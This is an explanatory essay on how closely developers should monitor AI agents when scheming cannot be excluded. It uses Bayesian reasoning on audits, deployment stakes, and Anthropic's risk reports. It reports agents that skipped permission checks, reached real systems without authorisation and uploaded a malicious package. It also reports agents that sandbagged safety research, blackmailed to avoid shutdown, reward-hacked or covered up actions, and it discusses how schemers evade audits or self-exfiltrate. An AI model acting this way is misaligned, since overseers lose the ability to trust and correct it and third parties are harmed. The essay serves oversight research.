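# How Closely to Monitor an AI Deployment When Scheming Cannot Be Ruled Out

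## The decision a developer has to make

Companies that build large language models increasingly run them as agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, editing files, running commands and calling other software without anyone watching each step. Monitoring an agent means having a person or another program examine what it does, to stop harm or at least find it. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and some forms slow the work down, so a developer has to decide how closely to monitor each use of a model.

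Monitoring agents would be a familiar quality control problem if they only made mistakes. It is harder when a model may be working against its developer and concealing it, which researchers call scheming. Developers run agents, but they cannot yet guarantee that the agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models before release.

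### What scheming is

Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer would reject, while it appears to cooperate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines it similarly, as pretending to be aligned (to have the aims the developer intended) while secretly following some other agenda. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI and its research partner explained the danger by comparison with a stock trader. A trader who breaks the rules and covers his tracks can look more compliant than an honest one who accepts lower gains, so a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

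Much bad behaviour falls outside the definition of scheming. *Scheming AIs* (2023), an early report on the idea, points out that deception alone is not scheming. A model that claims to have run a test it skipped has deceived its user but may have no further aim. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, calls behaviour "scheming-related" if it resembles scheming or may lead to it but lacks something the definition requires, such as concealment.

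Researchers' definitions of scheming differ slightly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds a requirement that the model act strategically, through multi-step plans. It also allows for scheming that begins during deployment, prompted by what the model reads while it works, as well as scheming instilled by training. If scheming can begin during deployment, tests run beforehand cannot rule it out.

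### Why tests leave some probability over

Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims and was OpenAI's partner in the 2025 work, lists three things that make scheming possible: aims that differ from the developer's, consistent pursuit of those aims, and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is in a test. It makes tests less reliable, because a schemer that recognises a test has good reason to pass it, so an honest model and a competent schemer would both be expected to pass. Apollo Research reports that models are getting better at recognising its tests.

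Tests can also miss rare behaviour, even if models cannot tell a test from real work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to put faults into code only in particular circumstances. Their usual audit missed the problem, although the monitoring that Anthropic uses on models in use caught it. This shows that a model with a serious fault can pass the audit. Audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises, and the researchers had picked a behaviour that would be hard for audits to detect, so one miss in four is weak evidence of how often audits fail.

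Some misalignment may never show in behaviour. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the definition Anthropic adopted in August 2026, which treats misalignment as a property of the computation inside the model and says it "need not be observable". Researchers have methods for inspecting that computation directly, but Anthropic says it has done only limited work of this kind on recent models.

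Developers judge how likely scheming is from tests, experience with earlier models and observation of real use, and they do not put the likelihood at zero. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Those ratings cover more than scheming, and they already take the company's safeguards into account, so they are low partly because of its monitoring.

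### Why developers deploy the model anyway

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It weighs that risk against the benefits lost by not deploying, which grow as agents take over work that used to need a person or a team. It says that a year earlier, the company's engineers would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine. Anthropic profits from deployment, so a reader may doubt that the case for adoption is as strong as the company believes. Still, it seems right to treat a small probability of scheming as one factor among several, since a developer that refused all use until the probability reached zero would never use a capable model.

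A developer also has to decide how closely to monitor a model it keeps from the public. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because of the damage it could do, but its own staff used the model heavily for coding, producing data and other work done with little supervision. The company thought it was the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that staff who trusted the model gave it more access and checked on it less often, much as people hire a skilled mountain guide for harder climbs than they would a novice.

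Real use also provides evidence that tests cannot. Anthropic relies on records of monitored internal use because the situations in them are real, so a model's ability to recognise a test does not distort the evidence.

### Deployments, blocking and review

A deployment is one use of a model with a fixed set of tools, permissions, users and volume of work, inside or outside the company. Tools and permissions limit what the model could damage, the users determine who might notice something odd, and the volume determines how many chances for harm arise. When any of these changes, the developer has a new deployment and should reassess. For example, in Anthropic's exercise with the faulty model, the harmful behaviour would not have appeared in the company's existing internal use, but a new tool could have brought it out.

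A blocking, or synchronous, monitor must approve an action before it runs. Card payments work this way. When a shopper taps a card, the bank that issued it approves or declines the payment before the shop completes the sale. The bank can stop a theft, but every honest customer has to wait for an answer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking monitor that Anthropic built for its own test environments in the summer of 2026. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into suspicious and ordinary, looks for attempts to break out of the environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

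Asynchronous monitoring means reviewing records of actions an AI has already taken. It resembles an audit, in which an accountant traces a sample of last year's payments to their invoices. The audit doesn't delay any payments, but the money has already left, so how useful the audit is depends on whether the firm can recover it or at least stop the next theft. At Anthropic, other models review records of most internal agent use and pass the most worrying cases to researchers, who examine around fifty a week by hand. Anthropic defends this arrangement mainly for actions that staff can reverse, and for those whose damage is small compared with the value of having caught the model misbehaving.

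Both forms of monitoring differ from containment, which limits what an agent can reach. Some engineers would put most of the effort into containment. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) accepts that limits matter but argues that they assume someone has predicted the failure, and that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted. Containment is part of the description of a deployment because it sets the agent's permissions, and monitoring is added to those permissions.

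### Three deployments

Deployment A is a coding assistant that works on a copy of some software inside an isolated computer with no internet connection and no passwords. An engineer reads the proposed change before anyone adopts it. Anthropic offers customers an environment where its coding agent, Claude Code, can run unattended, reasoning that tight limits on what the agent can access permit lighter oversight. The engineer could still overlook a fault in the code, or the isolation could fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems without authorisation because a contractor's supposedly closed test environment had an internet connection.

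Deployment B is an agent that can change production systems, the live services that customers and staff depend on. It restarts servers, alters databases and edits settings. It can do harm quickly, and while staff can restore some of what is lost from backups, they cannot recall private data once it has leaked. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that in March 2026 exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Much of the danger comes from the permission to make changes. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can write to a live database.

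Deployment C is an agent that works on the training and safety testing of the next model. It prepares training data, writes the code that runs the tests and labels the results. It could do harm without any of its actions looking alarming. Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe includes undermining safety research and corrupting the training data of later models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran models from several companies as agents in simulated high-stakes settings, and in some cases the agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect later outcomes. These simulations make the worry concrete, but they don't show how often this would happen in real work. Harm from this deployment might not become apparent until the next model is in use, and a corrupted safety test would leave the developer with unreliable evidence for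 its next decision.

The same model could do all three jobs. The developer would have the same doubt about the model in each case, but the consequences of being wrong would be very different.

### Three policies that are too simple

No single level of monitoring suits every deployment, though a uniform rule has real advantages: it is easy to state, outsiders can check it, and nobody can put a dangerous deployment in the wrong category. The light monitoring that suits the sealed coding assistant would leave the production agent nearly unchecked, while the heavy monitoring that the research agent needs would be wasted effort on the assistant. Human attention is the scarcest resource. If reviewers who can read fifty cases a week draw them evenly from all activity, they will spend most of their time on the busiest deployment, which may not be the most dangerous. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for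 heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, and they complain that developers currently set the level according to their engineering budgets.

More efficient technology weakens this objection somewhat. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. A developer could run such a light check on every deployment. But people still have to read the flagged cases, and deciding which to read first requires considering how the deployments differ. A developer can also misjudge which deployments are most dangerous. Anthropic says its monitoring effort had overlooked evaluations, where it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of records after the evaluations had run. The July incidents happened in evaluations.

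Another option is to block everywhere. Claude Code started out close to this. It could read files freely, but a user had to approve every file change, command and use of the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, which doesn't prove they were careless, since that many requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's finding that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them is stronger evidence against this option. The company then set up a restricted working area in which the agent could act largely without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

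Having a program approve actions in place of a person avoids mistakes caused by boredom, but the program still misses things. Anthropic's automatic checker for Claude Code stops about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviour before it runs, and that rate may not hold for a model that is hiding its aims. Each check also adds cost and delay, with very little benefit where the agent can only spoil a copy. In the research deployment, the harm may come from the combined effect of many small choices about data and labels, which a monitor that judges one action at a time is likely to miss.

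The remaining option is to do nothing until there is proof of scheming. This seems fair and saves money until proof turns up, but proof would be hard to get without monitoring. A schemer hides its aims by definition, and monitoring is one of the few things that could expose them. Anthropic has already had a minor version of this problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, recounts that outdated instructions caused an agent at the company to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. These further agents were also outside the company's monitoring, and staff learned of them when one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

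Years of use without a discovered schemer can count as evidence against scheming only if someone is looking for signs of it. A defender of waiting might cite such a record, and Anthropic reasons partly in this way. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of the company's August report, says much of the case rests on the claim that current models could not misbehave in secret without leaving signs, so an absence of signs counts in their favour. Even for a company that does look, thezvi doubts this inference, because Anthropic did not notice the open internet connection in its evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

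A developer who waits for proof of scheming also ignores the harm that models do without it. Anthropic's preliminary finding is that the summer's incidents came from motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and from recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither requires a hidden agenda, and a monitor that stopped the actions would have been useful whatever the motive.

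A developer needs a way to set the strength of monitoring for each deployment based on the probability that the model attempts something seriously harmful there, the harm that would follow, the cost of monitoring, and delay. A small probability can justify expensive monitoring when the possible loss is very large, and a much higher probability may justify little monitoring when the agent can damage only a copy. Blocking actions delays honest work, while reviewing them afterwards delays the response to harmful ones. A week's delay in responding might do no damage in the research deployment, provided nobody has yet trained the next model on the agent's output, but it could be ruinous in the production deployment.

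## How likely it is that the model is scheming

To decide how closely to monitor a model, a developer needs three separate quantities. People often discuss them as a single risk of misalignment, and they are easy to mix up because evidence about one can look like evidence about another.

### Credence, attempts and broken rules

Credence in scheming is the developer's estimate, after all its tests, of the probability that the model is a schemer. It concerns the model, so it is the same in every deployment.

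The attempt probability concerns a single deployment. It is the probability that the model tries something seriously harmful there over a stated period, such as a month. For scheming, the developer gets it from a multiplication:

attempt probability = credence in scheming × chance that a schemer acts in that deployment

Suppose we have 2% credence that the model is scheming. A schemer working as the sealed coding assistant (Deployment A) has little to gain, so the chance that it acts in a given month might be 1%, which makes the attempt probability 0.02%. If it could change production systems (Deployment B), the chance might be 10% and the attempt probability 0.2%. In the research deployment (Deployment C), where it could shape its successors, the chance might be 30% and the attempt probability 0.6%. These figures are invented, and the chance of acting is especially hard to estimate because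 it depends on what the schemer wants. In this example, the same model's attempt probability is thirty times higher in Deployment C than in Deployment A.

Attempts in different deployments are not independent, because they all depend on whether the model is a schemer. If a company with a hundred deployments like B treated each as a separate 0.2% risk, it would calculate an 18% chance of at least one attempt in the month. The right answer is about 2%, because there is a 98% chance that the model is not a schemer, in which case there are no attempts in any deployment. But if the model is a schemer, the company should expect about ten attempts that month.

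Developers can count how often a model breaks rules while pursuing an assigned task, but this is not scheming. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in one run) in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that the company's first search missed.

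A developer can't use the rate at which a model breaks rules as its credence that the model is scheming, because a reckless model with no hidden aims could break rules often, and a schemer could follow every rule until breaking one is worth it. The developer should add the expected harm from reckless rule-breaking to the expected harm from scheming.

The borderline case of scheming that worries Anthropic most involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm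 but still took offensive actions. It was pursuing its assigned task throughout, so this does not meet the definition of scheming. But developers rely on a model's written reasoning to tell recklessness from concealment, and in this case that reasoning may not have matched what the model was acting on.

### How Anthropic breaks the risk down

Anthropic published four assessments of this risk between October 2025 and August 2026, and its method changed over that time. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. It judged the chance of an attempt from an audit of the model's behaviour, trial use inside the company, monitoring of training, and experience with earlier models. It judged the chance of success from the design and coverage of its monitoring and security. Attempts here include more than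 scheming, because Anthropic counts any plainly undesirable action except honest mistakes, whether or not the model meant to raise the risk.

Estimating the chance of an attempt separately from its chance of success lets a developer lower the risk without learning anything new about the model, by making attempts less likely to succeed. But both estimates rely on the same tests of covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing. If a developer puts the chance of an attempt at 1% and its chance of success at 10%, the overall risk is 0.1%. If the model is much better at hiding than the tests suggested, both figures are too low. If each should be five times higher, the overall risk is 2.5%, or 25 times the original estimate.

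Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks down its estimate of expected harm by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. As thezvi paraphrases the definitions, misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and unknown otherwise. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to reveal it, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It is severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists.

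For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Adding up the results for the three kinds gives the total for the risks the analysis covers. Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
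| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The argument depends on a different factor in each row. Known misalignment certainly exists, since Anthropic has seen its models misbehave to get through difficult tasks, so the argument there depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic is only somewhat confident of stopping a model that is misaligned almost everywhere and has gone unnoticed, so the argument depends nearly entirely on such a model being very unlikely to exist. thezvi thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous an estimate that Anthropic would stop such a model, because nobody is likely to have mitigated misalignment that nobody has detected.

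A schemer does not fit neatly into either of the unknown rows. If it constantly weighs whether to act and decides against it, the hidden computation occurs on nearly every input, which would make the misalignment pervasive under Anthropic's definition even though the model's behaviour looks fine. If its hostile reasoning starts only when there is something worth taking, the misalignment is context-dependent. thezvi objects that the "context" could simply be the model's confidence that it is not in a test. The distinction matters because Anthropic is less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, and it lists as a limitation of its analysis that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

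thezvi also points out that the whole decomposition is true by definition, and doubts that anyone knows how to measure the terms. That seems right, but it does at least force a developer to fill in every blank, and a reader can then see which blank holds a guess.

### Why the rating rose

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* used almost the same words. The rating was still "very low" in April, then rose to "low" in August.

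According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a software engineering blog, Anthropic thought its evidence could still support a rating of "very low" but raised the rating mainly because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate even if the most likely value has not changed. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it understands its model, in which case the attempt probability is 0.1%. There is a 10% chance that it has badly misunderstood the model, in which case the attempt probability is 5%. Its overall estimate should be 0.59%, nearly six times the value it considers most likely.

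thezvi notices a simpler reason as well. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose as low, and the total cannot be lower than one of its parts.

The ratings also measure slightly different things in different documents. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm, but by April it had excluded them. All four ratings also take the company's safeguards into account, so nobody can infer from a rating of "low" how likely it is that the model is a schemer.

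### The argument from a clean record

Anthropic's case that its models are not schemers depends heavily on an argument that runs like this:

1. If the model were a schemer, it would have slipped by now.
2. Nobody has seen it slip.
3. So the model is probably not a schemer.

In April the company applied this first to its older models. It believed they were too poor at hiding to conceal a persistent bad aim across a very large volume of use, so warning signs should have appeared, and none had. It then argued that if its way of making models had not produced schemers before, it probably had not done so with Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this argument from continuity less weight than in earlier assessments, because ability had increased more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. The argument should help more with Model 2, the most capable model in the August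 report, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. thezvi reports that Model 2 was a smaller step up, and SiliconANGLE reports that staff use it heavily. However, any doubt about the Mythos models carries over to Model 2.

The premise that a schemer would have slipped up depends on models being bad at hiding. This is the first claim in Anthropic's August analysis: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Its evidence is that models do poorly on tests that require them to reason without writing the reasoning down, keep something out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at selected moments. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but stresses that all the evidence comes from evaluations.

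A poor score on a test of hiding could come from a model that can't hide things or from one that hides them well. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic itself considers the possibility of a model lowering its performance on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. There is also some evidence that training has made models' written reasoning less trustworthy. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recounts that training sometimes graded the reasoning itself, and that the model with the most exposure to this was better at concealment in tests. Anthropic accepts that if its claim about covert capabilities is false, many of its other claims fail too.

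A schemer might also decide not to risk getting caught and behave well for many months after release, as Anthropic acknowledged in April. Anthropic argued that for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, this was very unlikely without some intermediate failure first, meaning that clumsier schemers would have appeared and been caught before a patient one did. This is a decent argument if abilities grow gradually and each generation gets enough scrutiny before the next arrives. It is much weaker if a model's aims or abilities can change suddenly as models get larger, which Anthropic lists as another limitation.

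Whether anyone has seen a slip depends on what counts as one. The year before the latest incidents, researchers reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes covert code changes and mislabelled transcripts that also look a good deal like slips, although they happened in simulations. Anthropic's April update mentions rare cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively covered up what they had done. Anthropic does not think any of its models has a dangerous hidden goal that it pursues consistently, and it may well be right. But if a developer classifies every suspicious act as a known kind of misbehaviour, the second premise can never turn out false. The developer should decide beforehand what it would accept as a sign of scheming. Anthropic's April update includes a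 section on observations that could change its assessment.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is far better evidence than the company had in the spring. However, the scan looked for internet access, and much of the harm a schemer could do in the research deployment doesn't require it. The search also did not cover an incident that AISI reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says it still plans to assess.

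*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a case that supports both sides. Several Claude agents were working on a safety research task and shared a notebook. One of them had concerns about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores still looked normal, and staff learned what had happened only when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents made no attempt to hide their decision, which fits the claim that current models are not good at concealment. But they were holding back effort on safety research, and staff took three days to notice even though the decision was in writing.

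The notebook is also a small example of a problem raised in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Misalignment might spread from one running copy of a model to others after release, and a clean record from before release would not cover that. Redwood Research broadly agrees with Anthropic's assessment of this danger for Mythos Preview, but objects that the assessment seems to have had no effect on the overall rating.

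Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Even *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR to examine the August argument, relies only on Anthropic's own report.

### How much a clean audit should change the estimate

The developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a clean result should lower its credence that the model is scheming. The developer has to estimate its credence before the result (the prior) and the chance that a schemer would pass.

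If the prior probability of scheming is 5%, then among 1,000 models that look the same to the developer, 50 are schemers. Suppose that honest models always pass the audit and schemers pass half the time. Then 950 honest models and 25 schemers pass, so the probability that a model that passed is a schemer is 25 in 975, or 2.6%. If schemers instead pass nine times in ten, 45 of them pass, and the probability falls only to 4.5%.

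In general:

credence after passing = (prior × S) ÷ (prior × S + (1 − prior) × H)

where S is the chance that a schemer passes and H is the chance that an honest model does. What matters is the gap between S and H. If honest models also passed only nine times in ten, an audit that schemers pass nine times in ten would leave credence at exactly 5%, however thorough it looked.

If a developer repeats the audit and a schemer has a one-half chance of passing each time, regardless of earlier results, two clean results lower the credence that the model is scheming to 1.3%, and ten lower it to about 0.005%. But if the 25 schemers that passed the first audit did so because they recognise audits, they will pass every similar one, and credence will stay at 2.6%. Ten audits of the same kind may therefore provide little more evidence than one. An audit that a schemer would have to beat in a different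 way provides much more.

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It argues that experience with earlier models and the alignment audit each make such misalignment unlikely, and that experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of the actual training each make it somewhat unlikely. Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But at least two of these, experience with earlier models and the audit, assume that a badly misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of it. If that assumption is wrong, neither supports the conclusion.

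Both inputs to the formula are hard to estimate. To estimate S, a developer can train faulty models on purpose and count how many pass the audit. As the first section described, one of Anthropic's four faulty models passed. Setting S to 25% on that basis would lower a 5% prior to 1.3%. But four cases are very few, and a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became a schemer without anyone intending it.

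Anthropic's attempts to produce misaligned models provide some evidence about the prior probability of scheming. Anthropic did produce such models, but small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. This suggests that scheming does not arise from just any small change in training. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits what it can conclude.

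### Counting uneventful runs

Developers also have millions of ordinary runs in which nothing bad happened. If these runs could be treated as independent trials, a quick statistical method called the rule of three would give an upper bound on the probability of a bad event per run. After n runs without such an event, the probability would be below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 uneventful runs, the upper bound would be 0.1%.

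The rule gives the highest probability of an attempt per run that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each run has probability p of an attempt, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The rule assumes that the developer would have noticed an attempt, but correcting for imperfect monitoring is easy. If the monitoring examines half of the runs (50% coverage) and flags half of the harmful activity it examines (50% recall), then 3,000 runs count as only 750, and the bound rises to 0.4%.

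The assumption that all the runs are alike is a bigger problem. A cashier who plans to rob the safe only on the day it is full is honest on every other day, so observing more of those days reveals almost nothing about her plan. If only ten of the 3,000 runs gave a schemer an opportunity that mattered to its goals, the developer has ten trials, and the upper bound on the chance of an attempt at each opportunity is about 26%. (The shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.) If none of the runs gave it such an opportunity, the record puts no bound on what it would do when one arrives. The developer usually doesn't know which case it is in, because that depends on the schemer's goals.

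Many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from narrow training tasks or tests, which a patient schemer would have no reason to disrupt. The chance of an attempt therefore can't be estimated by dividing three by 481 million, which would give about six in a billion.

The rule works much better for reckless rule-breaking. A reckless model does not wait for the right moment to misbehave, so its past runs predict future ones fairly well as long as the tools and tasks stay the same. A developer can use uneventful runs to estimate, for example, how often its agents will delete the wrong files. Uneventful runs are useful evidence about scheming only if the model had a real chance to do serious harm, probably did not think it was being tested, and would have left traces that somebody checked, and there may not be many such runs.

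### Words or numbers

Anthropic's four ratings are all in words. One complaint about METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was that words can hide the difference between 0.01% and 1%. People might call both "very low", but they justify very different spending on monitoring. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $10,000 at a 0.01% chance and $1 million at a 1% chance.

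Words also make it hard to see how an assessment changed. "Low" in August could have meant that Anthropic thought misalignment was more likely than before, or that its best guess was the same but it was less sure. A sentence of explanation was needed to show which it meant, whereas a range of numbers would have shown this directly. There is also no agreed way to multiply probabilities expressed in words, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely".

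It is reasonable to prefer describing the probability of scheming in words rather than numbers. Nobody has measured it, so a figure such as 0.3% suggests more precision than the evidence supports, and other people will repeat the figure without its conditions. A company might also defend a published number that it should be revising. But a developer that avoids numbers still has to make a judgement about the probability. If it decides against an expensive monitor, it has acted as if the probability were below some level, whether or not it has written that level down.

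Published estimates of scheming itself can be far higher than these examples. *Scheming AIs* (2023) put the probability at about 25% if developers use ordinary training methods to produce models that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. That estimate came before today's agents and audits and was about a class of future models, so it should not be read as the probability that Mythos 5 or any other particular system is scheming.

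The probability of scheming after a clean audit depends heavily on the prior. If half of schemers would pass the audit, someone who starts at 25% should end up at 14%, and someone who starts at 5% should end up at 2.6%. If nine in ten would pass, they should end up at 23% and 4.5%. These two people could agree completely about the quality of the audit and still disagree about how much monitoring to use, and a weak audit will leave their estimates almost as far apart as they began.

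For an internal decision, the best compromise seems to be a range with a working figure inside it. The credence that the model is scheming and the chance that a schemer would act in each deployment would each get their own range and figure. A developer that writes "between 0.5% and 5%, working figure 2%" admits about as much uncertainty as one that writes "low", but its staff can check whether the choice of monitoring changes from one end of the range to the other.

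## How much harm a deployment could do

Knowing that a model has a 0.2% chance of attempting something harmful this month does not tell a developer how much monitoring to buy. The developer also needs the stakes of the deployment, which are the expected loss if a harmful attempt there meets no monitoring. An expected loss is an average over everything that might follow the attempt, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the agent that can change production systems (Deployment B), the estimate might look like this, with invented figures:

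| What follows an attempt | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It fails, or staff quickly repair the damage | 60% | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Services go down for a day | 30% | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Private customer data leaks | 9% | $20 million | $1.8 million |
| The agent destroys live data and the backups | 1% | $500 million | $5 million |

The last column adds up to stakes of about $7.1 million.

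The worst outcome in the table costs about seventy times that much. A developer that planned around the worst imaginable outcome would treat most deployments alike, because with enough bad luck almost any agent could contribute to a disaster. The severity of a single action is also a poor guide. Deleting a database sounds drastic but does little harm if staff can restore it from last night's backup. Mislabeling one transcript does almost no harm, but the harm adds up if an agent does it ten thousand times.

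The estimate assumes that all the deployment's safeguards are in place except the monitoring that the developer is deciding whether to add. These safeguards include backups, limits on access and the engineer who reads each change from the sealed coding assistant (Deployment A). The estimate should also include other people's losses. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, those companies suffered the direct damage, so a developer that counted only its own losses would have monitored too little.

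### What raises or lowers the stakes

Permissions matter most in Deployment B. If the agent there can change live data but not the backups, the harm in the last row of the table nearly disappears. The agent in Deployment A can only alter a copy. The agent in Deployment C works on the next model's training and safety tests. Its permissions look modest because it mostly writes files and labels data, but those files shape a model that many people will use.

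An AI with limited permissions can still have the access it needs to do serious harm. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, the settings that decide who can use which systems. The model still had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was considering, so Anthropic could not dismiss any of its main routes to catastrophe based on access alone. An agent can also gain access beyond its assigned permissions if it finds a working password. Outsiders are even less able to judge what a model could reach. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not told him which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

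How much harm extra copies add depends on the kind of harm. A company can lose a particular database only once, so ten agents with access to it are not ten times as dangerous as one. But the harm from mislabelled training data grows with every extra copy of Deployment C. Extra copies of Deployment A give a schemer more chances to get a fault past a tired engineer.

Anthropic would consider a severe impact very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing and revising everything the models produce. It thinks the danger is higher when models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior technical employees do. It thinks the danger then depends on how prone the models are to harmful behaviour and how well the company monitors them.

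This contrast changes both the model's ability and the amount of supervision, and a developer has to consider them separately. Deployment A may combine a very able model with close supervision. The supervision then helps only as far as the engineer can understand the code, and a better model could plant a fault that is harder to see. Deployments B and C are closer to the senior employee. Someone would notice within minutes if Deployment B took down a website, but a researcher who reads only the final scores from Deployment C might never look at the labels behind them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview both with and without frequent human involvement, so a single model can be at both ends of the contrast even within one company.

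Whether staff can undo the harm often matters more than how bad it looks at first. They can discard Deployment A's copy and start again, but they cannot recall data that leaks from Deployment B. They can reverse harm in Deployment C for a while, though doing so takes extra work. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The loss was small because staff noticed early. If they had found the problem after release, they might have had to repeat much more of the training and withdraw a product.

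Harm can also come from a single action or build up over time. Anthropic (2025) concluded in its pilot report that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harms that require a model to act reliably and avoid detection over a long period, but less against harms from a single action. This makes sense because a long campaign gives a model more chances to slip up than a single action does. The reassurance is therefore weakest for Deployment B. Deployment C mostly threatens harm that builds up, although one falsified safety test at the right moment could be enough to do serious harm. The loss from harm that builds up depends on how long it continues, and without monitoring it continues until somebody happens to notice it.

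A more capable model raises the stakes even if nothing else about the deployment changes. An older model in Deployment B might break something obvious and get stuck, while a newer one could work around the obstacle. A developer that switches to a more capable model should therefore re-estimate the stakes.

### Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic worries most about harms that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* lists eight "pathways" by which this could happen. The right-hand column below matches them to kinds of deployment.

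| Pathway | What the model would do | Deployments that open it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Hold back effort across a large amount of safety work | Research agents such as C |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil a particular project or result that matters | Research agents such as C |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in software for a later model to use | Any agent whose code the company adopts, including A |
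| Poisoning training data | Alter what future models learn from | C, and any agent whose output becomes training data |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there | Agents that can reach both the stored model and the internet, which may include B |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep itself running inside the company without permission | Agents that can start work on the company's computers, such as B and often C |
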